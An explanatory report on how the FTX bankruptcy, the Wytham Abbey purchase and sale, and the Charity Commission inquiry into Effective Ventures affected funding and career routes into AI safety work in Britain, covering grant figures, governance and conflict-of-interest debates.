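# The FTX collapse, Wytham Abbey and the Charity Commission inquiry into Effective Ventures: effects on AI safety careers in Britain

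## Effective Ventures and the British route into AI safety before November 2022

On 11 November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy. Its foundation had been one of the larger funders of Effective Ventures (EV), the Oxford charity that housed much of the effective altruism movement's career advice, training and events in Britain. Within weeks critics attacked EV for owning Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford. On 19 December the Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales, opened a statutory inquiry into EV, a formal investigation with legal powers to demand documents (*Charity Inquiry*, 2024). Several EV projects steered people towards AI safety, meaning technical and policy work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. How far did the loss of funding and the damage to EV's reputation change the number of people entering that work in Britain,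 the routes they took and the funding behind them?

### Effective altruism and its long-term wing

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good with money and careers. In 2011 it had two main organisations in Oxford, according to Kaufman's *CEA Disambiguation* (2022). Giving What We Can asked people to pledge part of their income to effective charities, and 80,000 Hours, named after the approximate number of hours in a career, gave careers advice. Global health was an early priority and still received substantial funding a decade later. Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2022* (2022) lists £3.8 million in grants to the Against Malaria Foundation.

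The movement's long-term wing, whose members call themselves longtermists, argues that people who will live in the future matter as much as people alive now, and that there could be vastly more of them if humanity lasts. On this view, an event that ended humanity would be a far greater loss than the deaths it caused at the time, so lowering the chance of such an event deserves a large share of anyone's effort. Two Oxford philosophers made the case in popular books, Toby Ord in *The Precipice* and William MacAskill in *What We Owe The Future*. Both were trustees of EV during the year to June 2022. Forethought, the EV project that promoted MacAskill's book, spent £1.66 million on marketing that year.

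Longtermists gave advanced AI high priority because a system more capable than its makers might pursue aims they did not intend and do irreversible damage. Effective altruists also consider how many people already work on a problem, since an extra person makes the most difference where there are fewest. BlueDot Impact's *About us* still gives this reason for training people in AI safety: "Too few people are working to make it go well." If the field is short of people, persuading a capable graduate to change career is a way of reducing the risk, and much of EV existed to do that.

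The calculation multiplies an enormous number of future people by a guess, because nobody can measure the probability of an event that has never happened. But many people never needed the calculation to justify working on AI safety. Somebody who expects dangerous AI within their own lifetime has reason enough to work on it for the sake of people already alive. They could enter the field without joining effective altruism, or stay in it after falling out with the movement.

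### One charity with eleven projects inside it

A new project that wants to take donations and employ people can set up its own charity or use an existing one as its fiscal sponsor. The British term is "fiscal hosting", according to the founders' guide *How to accelerate your new EA organization*. Takagi (2016), in *Fiscal Sponsorship*, describes the fullest version under American law. The sponsor owns the project, employs its staff and is liable for its debts. Donors can earmark gifts for the project, but the sponsor keeps final control over the money. In a looser version, the project remains a separate body, receives grants from the sponsor and is responsible for its own liabilities.

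EV's projects were not separate legal entities, although they had their own names, websites and directors, and many people took them for separate charities. EV handled their administration, and EV Ops' *Who we are* lists accounting, payroll, visas, grantmaking, fundraising and office management among its services. This was a good offer for a team of three or four people who had a grant but did not want to learn employment law.

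Effective Ventures consisted of two charities, EV UK and EV US. Its *Announcing Interim CEOs of EVF* explained in January 2023 that this was mostly for tax reasons. British donors get Gift Aid, a tax relief, only on gifts to a British charity, and American tax law similarly favours gifts to American charities. Most of the larger projects belonged to both charities. Until some point after June 2022, EV UK was the sole member of EV US, which made EV US its subsidiary.

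The Oxford effective altruists created an umbrella charity called the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2011. Over the years the charity began running conferences, supporting local groups and hosting an online forum, and people also used its name for the team that did this work. On 17 August 2022 the charity became Effective Ventures Foundation, while the team kept the old name. EV Ops announced the change publicly the next month in a post mainly about the operations team, and one reader had to ask whether the charity or the conference team was changing its name. From here on, CEA always means the conference and community team. In grant records from before the change, "via the Centre for Effective Altruism" usually refers to the charity.

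By November 2022 Effective Ventures (EV) housed eleven projects and three independent researchers, and five of the projects brought people into AI safety. The figures below come from EV and, for the courses, from BlueDot Impact.

| Project | What it offered | Scale before the crisis |
|---|---|---|
| CEA | Conferences, support for student and city groups, an online forum | 2,843 people at its main conferences and 2,055 at regional ones, year to June 2022 |
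| 80,000 Hours | Career advice, job board, podcast | Over 1,000 advice calls; core staff up from 12 to 17, same year |
| BlueDot Impact | Courses on AI safety and other subjects | 400 participants in an AI safety course, 2022 |
| EA Funds | Grants to individuals and young projects | Met its target of more than $20 million in grants, year to June 2022 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) | Research on AI policy, fellowships | First fellowship cohort chosen, same year |

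These numbers are worldwide, and most of them cover every cause that effective altruists care about. A conference-goer counted in the first row may have come to talk about malaria or battery hens, so the table shows the size of the programmes but not how many British people became AI safety researchers through them.

The other six projects were less directly connected to the route into AI safety. Longview Philanthropy advised wealthy donors, partly on reducing catastrophic risks, and Non-Trivial ran an eight-week programme for young people. Giving What We Can continued its work on giving pledges, and Forethought continued to develop ideas. *Asterisk* was a magazine, and Wytham Abbey was intended as a venue for workshops.

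### From a first event to a paid post

The student in this passage is an illustration. The programmes are real, and all of them were running or recruiting in 2021 and 2022.

Hannah reads mathematics at Oxford. A friend takes her to a talk by a student-run effective altruism group, and she leaves with a free book. In the year to June 2022, CEA funded or advised more than 40 such groups and made over 160 small grants for things such as books and event costs. Part of CEA's money came from Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of this work (called Coefficient Giving since 2025). Good Ventures, the foundation that funds much of Open Philanthropy's giving, mentions a March 2022 grant to CEA in *Centre for Effective Altruism* (2023).

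A few months later she goes to one of CEA's conferences, where students can meet researchers and employers. The two EV charities spent about £5 million on venues and events that year. Someone at the conference suggests a free call with 80,000 Hours. EV was funded mainly by individual donors and Open Philanthropy, so the same few sources probably paid for the call too.

The adviser thinks she should find out whether she likes the subject before committing to it, and points her to an AI safety course. When BlueDot Impact launched in late 2022, it said that participants read the literature, discuss it in groups, meet others considering the same move and look at what they could do next. The team had run earlier rounds of the course as AGI Safety Fundamentals. Open Philanthropy funded this work too. Good Ventures' *BlueDot Impact* (2023), which records a later grant, mentions its support in June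 2022.

Hannah now has a research idea and no income. She applies to EA Funds, which distributes its donors' money, for enough to live on while she tries the idea out. This was an ordinary thing to do. EV's two charities made grants to 826 individuals in the year to June 2022, totalling £11.9 million, an average of about £14,400 each. Those grants covered all causes, and individual amounts may have ranged from a travel bursary to a year's salary.

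With a piece of work to show, she wins a fellowship at GovAI, then one of the one-year Research Scholar posts it was setting up in 2022 for promising researchers. Open Philanthropy is again the main funder. Good Ventures' *Centre for the Governance of AI* records $2,537,600 over two years, partly to build what it calls a talent pipeline. The EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI* adds, by July 2022, over $600,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another grant-maker, and over $170,000 from EA Funds, which was an EV project like GovAI itself.

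Hannah has dealt with five organisations that look separate to her, but in law she has dealt with EV each time. Her employment contract at GovAI is with EV, which would also sponsor her visa if she needed one.

Real careers were less tidy. In *Jamie Bernardi since St John's*, Bernardi tells his Cambridge college how he applied for a grant to continue his AI research full-time, left his job at Audio Analytic, a Cambridge company, and became an independent researcher. While doing that work, he met his BlueDot co-founders. He writes that it had taken him four years to get to the front of the field, and that he started running the course because others needed a faster way in. This is only his own account, but it shows what the courses and fellowships were supposed to change. People could get into AI safety without them, but it took longer and they had to find each step for themselves.

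Some steps also lay outside EV. Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety Hub Safety Labs* describes a programme that matched students with mentors for AI safety research. Since September 2022, Open Philanthropy had been supporting the organisation that ran it. People could also get a doctorate or a job at an AI company without EV's help. How much a crisis at EV could damage recruitment therefore depends on how many people could not have entered the field without Hannah's route.

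### What the projects shared

Takagi warns that a sponsor can suffer when one of its projects brings on a lawsuit, a fine or bad publicity. At EV, one project's troubles could also harm the others. If a donor to one project turns out to be a fraud and the donor's creditors want the money back, they claim against the charity, which also employs career advisers and course organisers whose work the donor never funded. Earmarking a gift limits what the charity may spend it on, but does not make the project a separate debtor. A regulator likewise investigates the charity, so all the projects are then part of a charity under investigation.

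People in the movement disagreed about how much this mattered. One reader argued in a comment on Kaufman's post that EV was one organisation, since one board made the decisions, and that a complaint about any project was a complaint about EV. Kaufman replied that each project's director had about as much freedom as a chief executive, so it made little sense to think worse of CEA because another project had bought a manor house. Kaufman's argument is stronger for judging who did good work, but creditors, regulators and anyone whose salary came from EV had to deal with the legal body.

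This legal body had grown fast. EV UK's income rose from £18.6 million in the year to June 2021 to £55.7 million the following year. A £17 million gift for Wytham Abbey accounts for much of the increase, but income would have doubled without it. In mid-2022 CEA reported that the operations team had grown from 7 full-time posts to 20 in six months and was supporting more than 120 staff across 11 organisations. It expected to manage $80 million that year, twice the previous year's budget, and was considering new offices in Boston and New York. CEA also acknowledged in the update that the team, then five people, had struggled with the work in 2021 and should have hired sooner.

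Management had not kept up with the charities' growth. Neither charity had a chief executive, and project directors reported straight to the boards. In November 2022 EV UK's board had five unpaid trustees, two of whom also had roles in FTX's philanthropy. The only in-house lawyer had started in July 2022 and covered the projects operating in Britain; EV US had no full-time in-house lawyer. The Charity Commission later found that EV UK had no dedicated finance team until 2022, and that it had financial policies but did not follow them or review them regularly as its income grew. There was also no clear procedure for a project that ran out of money. During 2022 some projects spent grants that the FTX Foundation had promised but not yet paid, so the money came from EV's general funds.

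All of this was visible at the time. When EV Ops announced its new name in September 2022, one reader hoped it would lead to "a major reassessment of how governance is structured". The trustees had already begun to discuss reform. Their risk register listed a review of governance and the board's make-up for the last quarter of the year, and FTX failed six weeks into that quarter.

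## The FTX Future Fund's grants in Britain and their loss

FTX was once the world's second-largest cryptocurrency exchange, where customers deposited money to trade digital currencies such as bitcoin. Its co-founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, assured them that their deposits were safe while he moved billions of dollars to Alameda Research, a hedge fund he also controlled. Neumeister (2026), in *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*, reports that he spent some of the customers' money on property, political contributions and investments. He falsified business records to hide this. In November 2022 customers rushed to withdraw their deposits. FTX could not pay them and filed for bankruptcy on 11 November.

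A New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023, and Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison the following year. Kaplan put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders.

Bankman-Fried has lost every challenge the courts have decided so far. Kaplan refused him a new trial in April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Sam Bankman-Fried’s Motion for New Trial Rejected by US Judge* (2026). On 12 June a federal appeals court upheld the conviction, the sentence and an order to forfeit $11.02 billion. He had argued that the jury should have heard evidence that his investments were sound and that people would eventually get their money back. According to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026), the judges answered that the fraud on customers was complete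 as soon as he transferred their money to Alameda, whatever he believed about returning it later.

He petitioned the Supreme Court on 10 September 2026. The government's response was due on 16 November, and in late October the court had no date for deciding whether to take the case, according to EconoTimes' *Bankman-Fried’s $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026). He has also asked President Trump for a pardon. By the summer of 2026, FTX's bankruptcy estate had scheduled payments that would bring customers to 105% of their allowed claims. But the estate values those claims at November 2022 prices, so customers missed the later rise in cryptocurrency prices.

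### How the Future Fund chose its grants

The FTX Foundation's Future Fund paid for work on humanity's long-term prospects. It opened in late February 2022, mostly with Bankman-Fried's money, and aimed to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year (Howcroft, 2023, *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*, Reuters). MacAskill, the EV trustee, was on its team.

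The fund found projects in three ways, and published figures for each in June 2022.

| Method | Who found the projects | Grants and investments | Value | Of which AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | More than 100 people outside the staff, each with a budget to give away | 168 | $31m | 60, worth $11m |
| Open call | Applicants, who had three weeks to apply | 69 | $27m | 15, worth $5m |
| Staff-led grants | The fund's own staff | 25 | $73m | 1, worth $5m |

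In all, the fund reported 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. AI accounted for 76 of them, worth about $20 million, and effective altruism for 61, worth about $34 million. By September the fund had committed over $160 million.

The fund had an unusual regranting programme, which gave each regrantor a budget of between $100,000 and a few million dollars. A regrantor who knew a capable student, or someone with a good idea and no income, could propose a grant. Staff then checked the proposal for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the community, and usually decided within 72 hours. More than 60 other people had no budget but could recommend grants through a short form. The fund paid regrantors according to how much they gave and how good the grants were, and part of the payment depended on whether the fund later supported the same projects itself.

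The fund did not publish the regrantors' names. Some people asked for a list so that they could write to whoever covered their subject. Others replied that applicants would flood the regrantors with emails and court them at parties, and that someone could study a regrantor's blog and design a project to match it. But secrecy made favouritism harder to spot, and it left anyone who knew no regrantor with only the open call, which drew over 1,700 applications and funded about one in 25. One person with connections to both effective altruism and cryptocurrency heard of the fund only in mid-April, after the call had closed. In June the fund had no plans for another call in the following few months.

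A few large grants and investments, of $500,000 or more each, made up $109 million of the $132 million, while the 119 smallest, each under $50,000, totalled about $2 million. A small grant could still matter a great deal to the person who received it. For example, one regrant of $50,000 was for six months of AI safety research by one person.

The fund's staff thought other funders would have paid for most of the best projects that received their own large grants. They hoped regranting would turn up projects they would otherwise never have heard of. If they were right about both, losing the fund was more serious for an unknown researcher with a $50,000 grant than for an established organisation with a grant of several million dollars.

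### Different totals for AI safety

Published figures for FTX's spending on AI safety range from $20 million to more than $530 million, mostly because they include different things.

The $20 million covers grants in the fund's own AI category up to June 2022. A later estimate from its grants database is about $32 million because it includes grants up to 1 August. It leaves out later grants because many recipients had to return the money.

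The largest total is the New York Times's count of more than $530 million given or promised to over 70 AI-related organisations. *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI* cited this count in December 2022. Of the total, $500 million was an investment in Anthropic, the American AI company, so it should not be counted as money that British students and researchers lost. The same article puts the Future Fund's AI safety funding at $30 million, which is close to the August estimate.

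The fund's categories also make it hard to total its spending on AI safety careers in Britain. A conference where a mathematics student meets AI safety researchers might be listed under effective altruism, even though it helps that student enter the field. Counting only the AI category would miss such spending, but adding the whole effective altruism category would include a lot of work on other causes.

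### Recipients in Britain

The fund later took down its website, but archived copies of its grant lists survive. The table below shows British recipients from those lists, including projects that belonged to EV.

| Recipient | Amount announced | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Longview Philanthropy (EV) | $15,000,000 | Its own grants for global priorities research, nuclear weapons policy and other long-term issues |
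| CEA (EV) | $13,940,000 | Conferences, student groups and online resources |
| Non-Trivial (EV) | $1,000,000 | Careers outreach to students |
| Giving What We Can (EV) | $700,000 | Encouraging effective giving |
| Charity Entrepreneurship, London | $470,000 | Starting new charities in health security |
| Gabriel Recchia, Cambridge | $380,000 | Research on checking language models' answers |
| Cecil Abungu, Cambridge | $160,000 | A book on longtermist ideas in historical African thought |
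| A student at the London School of Economics | $50,000 | A master's degree |
| A student at the Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | $7,500 | A summer of research |

These nine grants total $31.7 million, of which $30.6 million was for the four EV projects. The British total may be higher, because many entries for individuals give no location. But much of this money would have left the country, because Longview could pass its grant on to recipients anywhere and CEA supported conferences and student groups around the world.

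Only Recchia's grant was plainly for AI safety research. Recchia planned to train versions of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to find flaws in the arguments that other models gave for their answers, and then to test whether this helped non-experts judge if an answer was correct. This matters for safety because people may have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. The grant was $380,000, a little over 1% of the table's total.

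The CEA grant mattered more for careers, since someone like Hannah, the imaginary Oxford student, began in student groups and at conferences. It must have been a staff-led grant, because neither the open call nor the regrantors gave as much as $13.94 million to effective altruism in total. The staff thought the best projects among the staff-led grants would mostly have found other funders. Later funding records would be needed to establish whether CEA replaced the money.

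University researchers in Britain received fairly little. Howcroft counted at least 20 researchers at leading universities with grants of more than $100,000 each, and over $13 million for university-linked projects worldwide. The table lists two British university grants of more than $100,000, which total $540,000.

These are all sums the fund announced. The entries typically begin "We recommended a grant" or "This regrant will support", and they give no payment dates. Howcroft describes the $132 million as spent, but "committed" is safer, because a recipient could wait months for an approved grant. EV certainly received some FTX money, since it later repaid the estate, but the $30.6 million listed for its projects is the amount announced, and EV may have received a different amount.

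### Grants that never arrived

The Future Fund's team resigned as FTX was failing. Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022) dates the resignation to Thursday 10 November, while Howcroft dates the announcement to the 11th, the day of the bankruptcy filing. Nick Beckstead, Leopold Aschenbrenner, Avital Balwit, Ketan Ramakrishnan and MacAskill signed the resignation statement. They wrote that they could no longer process grants and had basic questions about the honesty of the business that funded them. They said there were probably "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor".

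Korbinian Kettnaker was waiting for a $158,000 grant that the Future Fund had approved. He had started a PhD in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge that October and expected it to take four years. The grant was for his tuition fees of about £27,000 a year and a stipend of £18,000 a year. At the exchange rate in Howcroft's article, it was worth about £127,000, which would have covered a little under three years of fees and stipend.

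By November none of the funding had arrived. Kettnaker was not worried, because his first bill was not due until the end of term. When he saw the news about FTX, he did not at first connect it with his own funding. His college gave him until 31 January 2023 to find another source. He could not find one, so he asked the university to hold his place for the rest of the academic year and left on 1 February, about four months into his PhD.

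Kettnaker's subject was not AI safety, so he should not be counted among the AI safety researchers Britain lost. But an AI safety student with the same kind of grant could have run into the same trouble. Kettnaker had started his degree relying on a promise from a single funder, and his college needed to know who would pay. He had only two and a half months to find some £45,000 a year, while other people who had lost FTX grants were also looking for money.

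At EV, some projects had gone further and spent FTX money before it arrived. Suppose the foundation had promised a project £300,000, and the project hired two people and booked a venue while it waited. EV had to pay the salaries and the venue, because it was the employer and had signed the contracts. If the project had spent £120,000 by the time FTX failed, that money was gone, and EV had no donor to recover it from. (The figures are invented, but this is how the arrangement worked.)

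EV covered the cost from its general funds, which it could otherwise have used for any of its projects. An employee of an EV project could therefore still receive a salary after the FTX grant failed, at least for a while, whereas Kettnaker had no larger organisation to cover his fees. But a project with no FTX funding could lose money because another project had counted on an FTX grant. EV had no set procedure for such cases and had to settle them in the middle of a crisis.

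Spending grants before they arrived was less reckless than it may look now. The fund was publicly giving away tens of millions of dollars, and a small team that waited for every transfer might have lost a good candidate or a conference date. But a charity that lets its projects spend promised money is in effect lending to them, so it needs to know how much it has lent and what happens if the donor fails.

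### Grants already in the bank

People who had received their grants might have been paid with money from FTX's defrauded customers, and American bankruptcy law might allow the estate to demand it back. In February 2023 FTX asked recipients of payments from the bankrupt companies to return the money by the end of the month, and warned that it could sue those who refused. The request did not name the Future Fund, so a student with a grant could not be sure that it applied.

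Mark Felger, an American lawyer, told Howcroft that about a dozen recipients in Europe and the United States had contacted him. Their grants ranged from $100,000 to $2 million. None of those he had spoken to had received a formal demand by April 2023, and many planned to wait. One American student was already trying to return more than $150,000. The student guessed from online groups that hundreds of university students had each received $10,000 to $50,000, but nobody appears to have checked the number.

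A researcher living on a grant could keep spending it and risk owing a year's salary later, or set the money aside and either find other income or stop work. Even a grant the fund had paid in full could therefore fail to support research. None of the recipients Howcroft describes in this position was clearly British, so it is hard to say how many AI safety researchers in Britain faced this choice.

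### Money that people had expected

The largest loss was money that FTX had not yet promised to anyone. In June 2022 the Future Fund expected to grant about $25 million more soon. It had also set aside more than $100 million for the regranting trial, of which regrantors had used only about $31 million. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* puts the total loss at several hundred million dollars a year, on average, compared with what people had expected a year earlier.

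That annual figure is more than the fund had committed in total by September 2022. It covers the whole world and every cause, so only a small part of it would have paid for AI safety careers in Britain. It is also an estimate of what people had hoped for. Those hopes depended on a fortune that Bankman-Fried had built partly with other people's deposits, and FTX might never have had that much to give if it had been run honestly.

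The hopes still affected people's decisions. A student deciding whether to leave a job in the summer of 2022 could reasonably assume that AI safety grants would be easier to get the following year. EV was also planning for growth, though FTX was not its only reason for optimism.

How much Britain lost therefore depends on the baseline. Compared with January 2022, before the Future Fund opened, the main damage was grants promised but never paid, money that recipients had to return, and disruption to people who had relied on either. The loss was several times larger compared with what people expected that summer, and included courses, posts and research projects that nobody had yet proposed.

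## The purchase and sale of Wytham Abbey

Wytham Abbey is a fifteenth-century manor house about 5 km from Oxford. It is Grade I listed, the strictest protection English law gives to historic buildings. According to the agent's listing from its later sale, Zoopla's *27 bed detached house for sale*, it had 18 bathrooms, about 27,000 square feet of floor space and 23 acres of grounds.

EV bought Wytham Abbey on 1 April 2022 for a little under £15 million, as a venue for workshops and conferences. Open Philanthropy, not FTX, paid for it. Good Ventures records two grants totalling £17,324,697 for buying, renovating and running the house. Owen Cotton-Barratt, the EV trustee who proposed the purchase, and his wife also committed a small part of the cost, so that they would have some of their own money at stake.

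People still connect the house with FTX. Civil Society's *Historic manor house sold by crypto-backed charity for under £6m* (2026) does so in its headline, although the article explains that the money for the house did not come from cryptocurrency. FTX did affect the purchase indirectly. Open Philanthropy committed the money in November 2021, when it expected FTX to put large sums into the same kinds of work and good projects seemed scarcer than money. A year later FTX was bankrupt, and Open Philanthropy judged the house by a much stricter standard.

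### The case for a conference house

Cotton-Barratt got the idea from academic workshops. As a doctoral student he had been to Oberwolfach, a mathematics research centre funded by the German government, and he later attended a meeting at the Brocher Foundation on how to measure the global burden of disease. He found that people there were free to explore new ideas instead of showing off results because someone else handled the practical arrangements. He wanted a similar place for people asking what is most important to do in the world, a question that had led many of them to work on the risk of human extinction.

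He looked for properties with at least 20 bedrooms within about 50 minutes of Oxford and found three for sale. Two of them, priced at about £6 million and £9 million, each had only one large room, which held perhaps 40 people and would have had to serve for both meals and workshop sessions. Both also needed work that he expected to cost millions and take years. Wytham was larger and easier to reach, and it had several big rooms. He calculated that, for events that would happen anyway, owning it would cost somewhere between moderately less and slightly more than hiring venues. His main argument was that a permanent venue would lead to good workshops that nobody would otherwise hold.

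Claire Zabel assessed the proposal for Open Philanthropy, where she ran the programme for growing the longtermist community. Her team judged grants by how many promising people per dollar they would lead into careers in areas such as AI safety. The team had surveyed about 200 people who were involved or interested in longtermist work, and in-person events had strongly influenced many of them. The most influential events tended to be those where newcomers met experienced people who worked in the field full-time.

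The survey is decent evidence for holding events, and it fits the route taken by Hannah, the imaginary Oxford student, who went to a conference before she spoke to a careers adviser. It is much weaker evidence for buying a house. Everyone who answered was already involved or interested, so the survey missed people who had gone to an event and lost interest. A student can also meet an experienced researcher in a hired hotel. To justify the purchase, Open Philanthropy needed to believe that buying a house would lead to more or better events than spending the same money on hiring venues.

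Zabel had practical reasons for believing this. Open Philanthropy was supporting dozens of events a year, many of them in Britain and the San Francisco Bay Area. Hiring a venue near the main centres often cost between $30,000 and $100,000, although short student events could cost nearer $10,000. Suitable venues were booked long in advance. Some had faults that organisers discovered only once an event had begun, and a few groups had to move halfway through. Organisers who returned to the same house would not have to learn a new building and find new suppliers each time.

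The financial case depended on resale. If EV bought a house for £15 million and sold it a few years later for £13 million, the purchase would have cost £2 million plus upkeep. Zabel's team therefore estimated the net cost at a few million dollars. It accepted that the investment might lose money but thought it unlikely to lose most of its value. The team was also experimenting with approving well-prepared proposals by default if they matched its priorities, and the estimated cost seemed small enough for that policy to apply.

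Zabel already had doubts about the purchase, because Cotton-Barratt did not want to run the house himself over the following years and the repairs might cost more than he forecast. She also wondered whether the purchase was moving too fast, and whether anyone had worked out in enough detail which events would use the building. If the venue turned out to be less cost-effective than the alternatives, EV would sell it and spend the proceeds on its own operations, as Open Philanthropy later explained in its record of the grants. That money would replace some of the grants that EV would otherwise have received.

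### Two years of workshops

Effective Ventures had appointed a managing director and hosted seven groups as a trial by the end of June 2022. Over the next twelve months the house held about 30 workshops and conferences, according to Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2023* (2023). The project hired a house manager, a chef and other staff, and repaired the wiring, heating, drainage and fire safety systems. Wytham therefore needed a fair amount of work too, though much less than Cotton-Barratt expected the cheaper houses to need. By July 2023 the project had planning consent for a change of use and aimed to hold about 40 events in the coming year.

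For most of 2022 very few people knew that EV owned the house, because EV had not announced the purchase. A *New Yorker* profile of MacAskill mentioned it in August as an example of the movement spending more of its money on itself, but this attracted little attention. One effective altruist read the profile without noticing the mention, and was shocked and angry to learn about the house in December from a tweet by Émile Torres, a critic of the movement.

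FTX had gone bankrupt only the month before, and some effective altruists had already lost some trust in their leaders. EV had used its old name, the Centre for Effective Altruism, when it bought the house, so many people blamed the conference team, which had played no part in the decision. Zabel later admitted that she had thought of the house as a resource for people working on existential risk, and had not considered enough how the charity's name would make it look like a project of the whole movement. The Charity Commission's report on its inquiry into EV does not mention the house.

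### Extravagance

Effective altruists ask donors to compare every pound they give with what it could do elsewhere, yet a charity at the centre of the movement had bought a mansion for meetings. One critic calculated that £15 million invested in the stock market would earn roughly £1 million a year, enough to hire many conference rooms. Others suspected that the people who would enjoy the house had found it too easy to justify buying it.

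Defenders answered that ordinary academic buildings cost more than Wytham. A professor at the University of New Mexico estimated that his department's building would cost about $44 million to build new. Germany's Max Planck Institutes have a castle in the Alps for their conferences, and he thought such surroundings helped people think, which may well be true. But a university department uses its building every working day for decades, while Wytham held about 30 events in its first full year. Even if attractive venues improve conferences, a critic could still doubt that Wytham was among the best uses of £17 million.

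Cotton-Barratt pointed out that EV had not diverted the money from other uses, because Open Philanthropy gave it for this project. EV had to decide whether to act as the project's sponsor, and he thought the purchase would probably have gone ahead through another organisation if EV had refused. This is a good answer to donors who feared that EV had spent their money on a manor house, but it doesn't justify Open Philanthropy's decision to fund the purchase, since Open Philanthropy could have given the money to any other project.

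Another critic noticed that Cotton-Barratt's explanation would have read almost the same if the house had cost £1.5 million or £150 million. Cotton-Barratt had described what a good venue does for a group of researchers without putting a value on it. Zabel gave more detail about costs but did not publish an estimate of what the events were worth either, so readers could not check whether the house was worth the price.

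### Late disclosure

Cotton-Barratt said that he disliked creating hype and had planned to announce the house once outside groups could apply to use it. Zabel said that Open Philanthropy normally published its grants within three months of the first payment, but had a backlog. *Reflections on Wytham Abbey*, a community critique, treats the backlog as understandable but the decision to delay the announcement as a mistake. It also criticises the lack of published reasoning for the purchase, which left people to judge it by what they already thought of effective altruism.

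EV's official filings came too late to help. The Charity Commission's *Accounts and annual returns* shows that EV submitted its accounts for the year of the purchase on 6 October 2023, which was 159 days late and eighteen months after it bought the house.

Some people in the movement thought the demand for openness unreasonable. One of them counted 44 Open Philanthropy grants of at least $10 million and asked how many of those anyone had expected to debate in advance. A charity that had to defend every large decision in public would get less done, because explaining decisions takes staff time. But EV could have published a page in April 2022 giving the price, the donor and the reasons, without holding a debate. Critics would probably still have disliked the purchase, but they would not have found out about it from a hostile tweet a few weeks after FTX failed.

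### Zabel's two roles

Zabel had been a trustee of EV since July 2019, and she investigated her employer's grant to EV. A charity manager who had submitted at least 200 funding applications over twelve years wrote that he was astounded by this. He had heard that funders sometimes took seats on the boards of charities they supported, but had never come across a case. He could not see why a colleague of Zabel's had not assessed the application instead.

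She replied that the practice was common among large funders. She had joined EV's board partly because she expected the two roles to help each other. The leaders of both organisations knew about it, and EV did not pay her. Others defended her by arguing that she gained nothing personally from the grant and that her recommendation had to pass further review at Open Philanthropy. They also argued that a funder on the board learns things a charity would never put in an application, and that this benefit is lost if the board member has to stay out of the decision. One of these defenders still thought Open Philanthropy should have disclosed her two roles from the start.

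Nobody produced evidence of bad faith, but Zabel had to act in EV's interests as a trustee while also judging, as a grant investigator, whether EV deserved the money. The interests of the funder and the charity would usually coincide, but they could differ over a fifteenth-century building. A funder can stop paying for one after a few years, while the charity still owns it and has to maintain it.

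Cotton-Barratt's position made this worse, because he took his own proposal to a board on which he sat. Of Effective Ventures' six trustees in November 2021, one was proposing the project, another was assessing it for the donor, and only four had neither role. An outside assessor might have reached the same conclusion, but would have had less reason to trust Cotton-Barratt's forecasts and more reason to press him on resale. Open Philanthropy and EV kept this overlap between staff and board. Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2025* (2025) discloses that Zabel left the board in March 2024 and that another Open Philanthropy employee, Eli Rose, was a trustee by then.

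### The decision to sell

The project's money was due to run out at the end of April 2024. Max Daniel evaluated the project for Open Philanthropy and recommended that the funder stop funding it and that EV sell the house.

Daniel began with the events the house had already held and excluded the building's value. The running costs alone were clearly higher than what Open Philanthropy was now willing to pay for the benefits. FTX's collapse had led it to raise its funding bar, the amount of good a project must promise per dollar. Daniel wrote that the house would have comfortably passed the old bar.

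Daniel then considered whether the house would do better in future. This was a much closer decision, because there were reasons to expect both lower costs and more useful events. Bad publicity mattered mainly here, because some organisations might avoid a venue that newspapers had criticised. Some of these organisations were more worried about being linked with effective altruism in general. He ranked publicity among his ten most important considerations but not among the top three. He gave more weight to the venue's track record and to its limited number of bedrooms and bathrooms, which ruled out some kinds of event.

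EV could still have kept the house if somebody else had paid to run it. Daniel therefore compared owning it with other investments, including the rent EV was giving up and what the money could do in other projects. He concluded that keeping the house would cost more than any new donor was likely to cover. EV's board made the final decision, but it had little freedom to refuse. It had agreed to the possibility of a sale when it accepted the grants, and Open Philanthropy gave EV UK £14.4 million in the year to June 2024, nearly half of its income.

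Many people inside the movement did not believe that cost-effectiveness was the real reason, and they had some grounds for suspicion. In Open Philanthropy's review of 2023, its chief executive, Alexander Berger, listed the house among the things he had changed his mind about. As co-chief executive at the time of the grant, he had seen no major risk to Open Philanthropy itself and had not tried to stop the grant. He had not foreseen that the house would become "a symbol of EA hypocrisy and self-servingness" and harm people who had nothing to do with it. Berger did not much mind that the grant now fell below the funding bar. He thought that if a funder's expected money halves, some of its old grants should look less attractive, and that if none do, it was spending too cautiously before.

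Berger's and Daniel's accounts can both be true, because Berger regretted buying the house, while Daniel was considering whether to keep paying for it. Daniel also said that if the figures had come out better, he would have spent more time on the wider damage to reputation, which he guessed was a moderately strong reason against the house. He expected that Open Philanthropy's leaders would also have examined a recommendation to continue more closely than usual. Wytham failed the financial test first, but publicity might have closed it even if it had passed.

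### What the house cost

EV put the house on the market in 2024 at the price it had paid. The asking price later fell to £12 million, and another version of the Zoopla listing gives £5.95 million. EV attributes the cuts to valuers' advice that demand had weakened considerably since 2022. It completed the sale in November 2025 for £6 million (£5.95 million according to Civil Society), about the price of the cheapest house that Cotton-Barratt had rejected.

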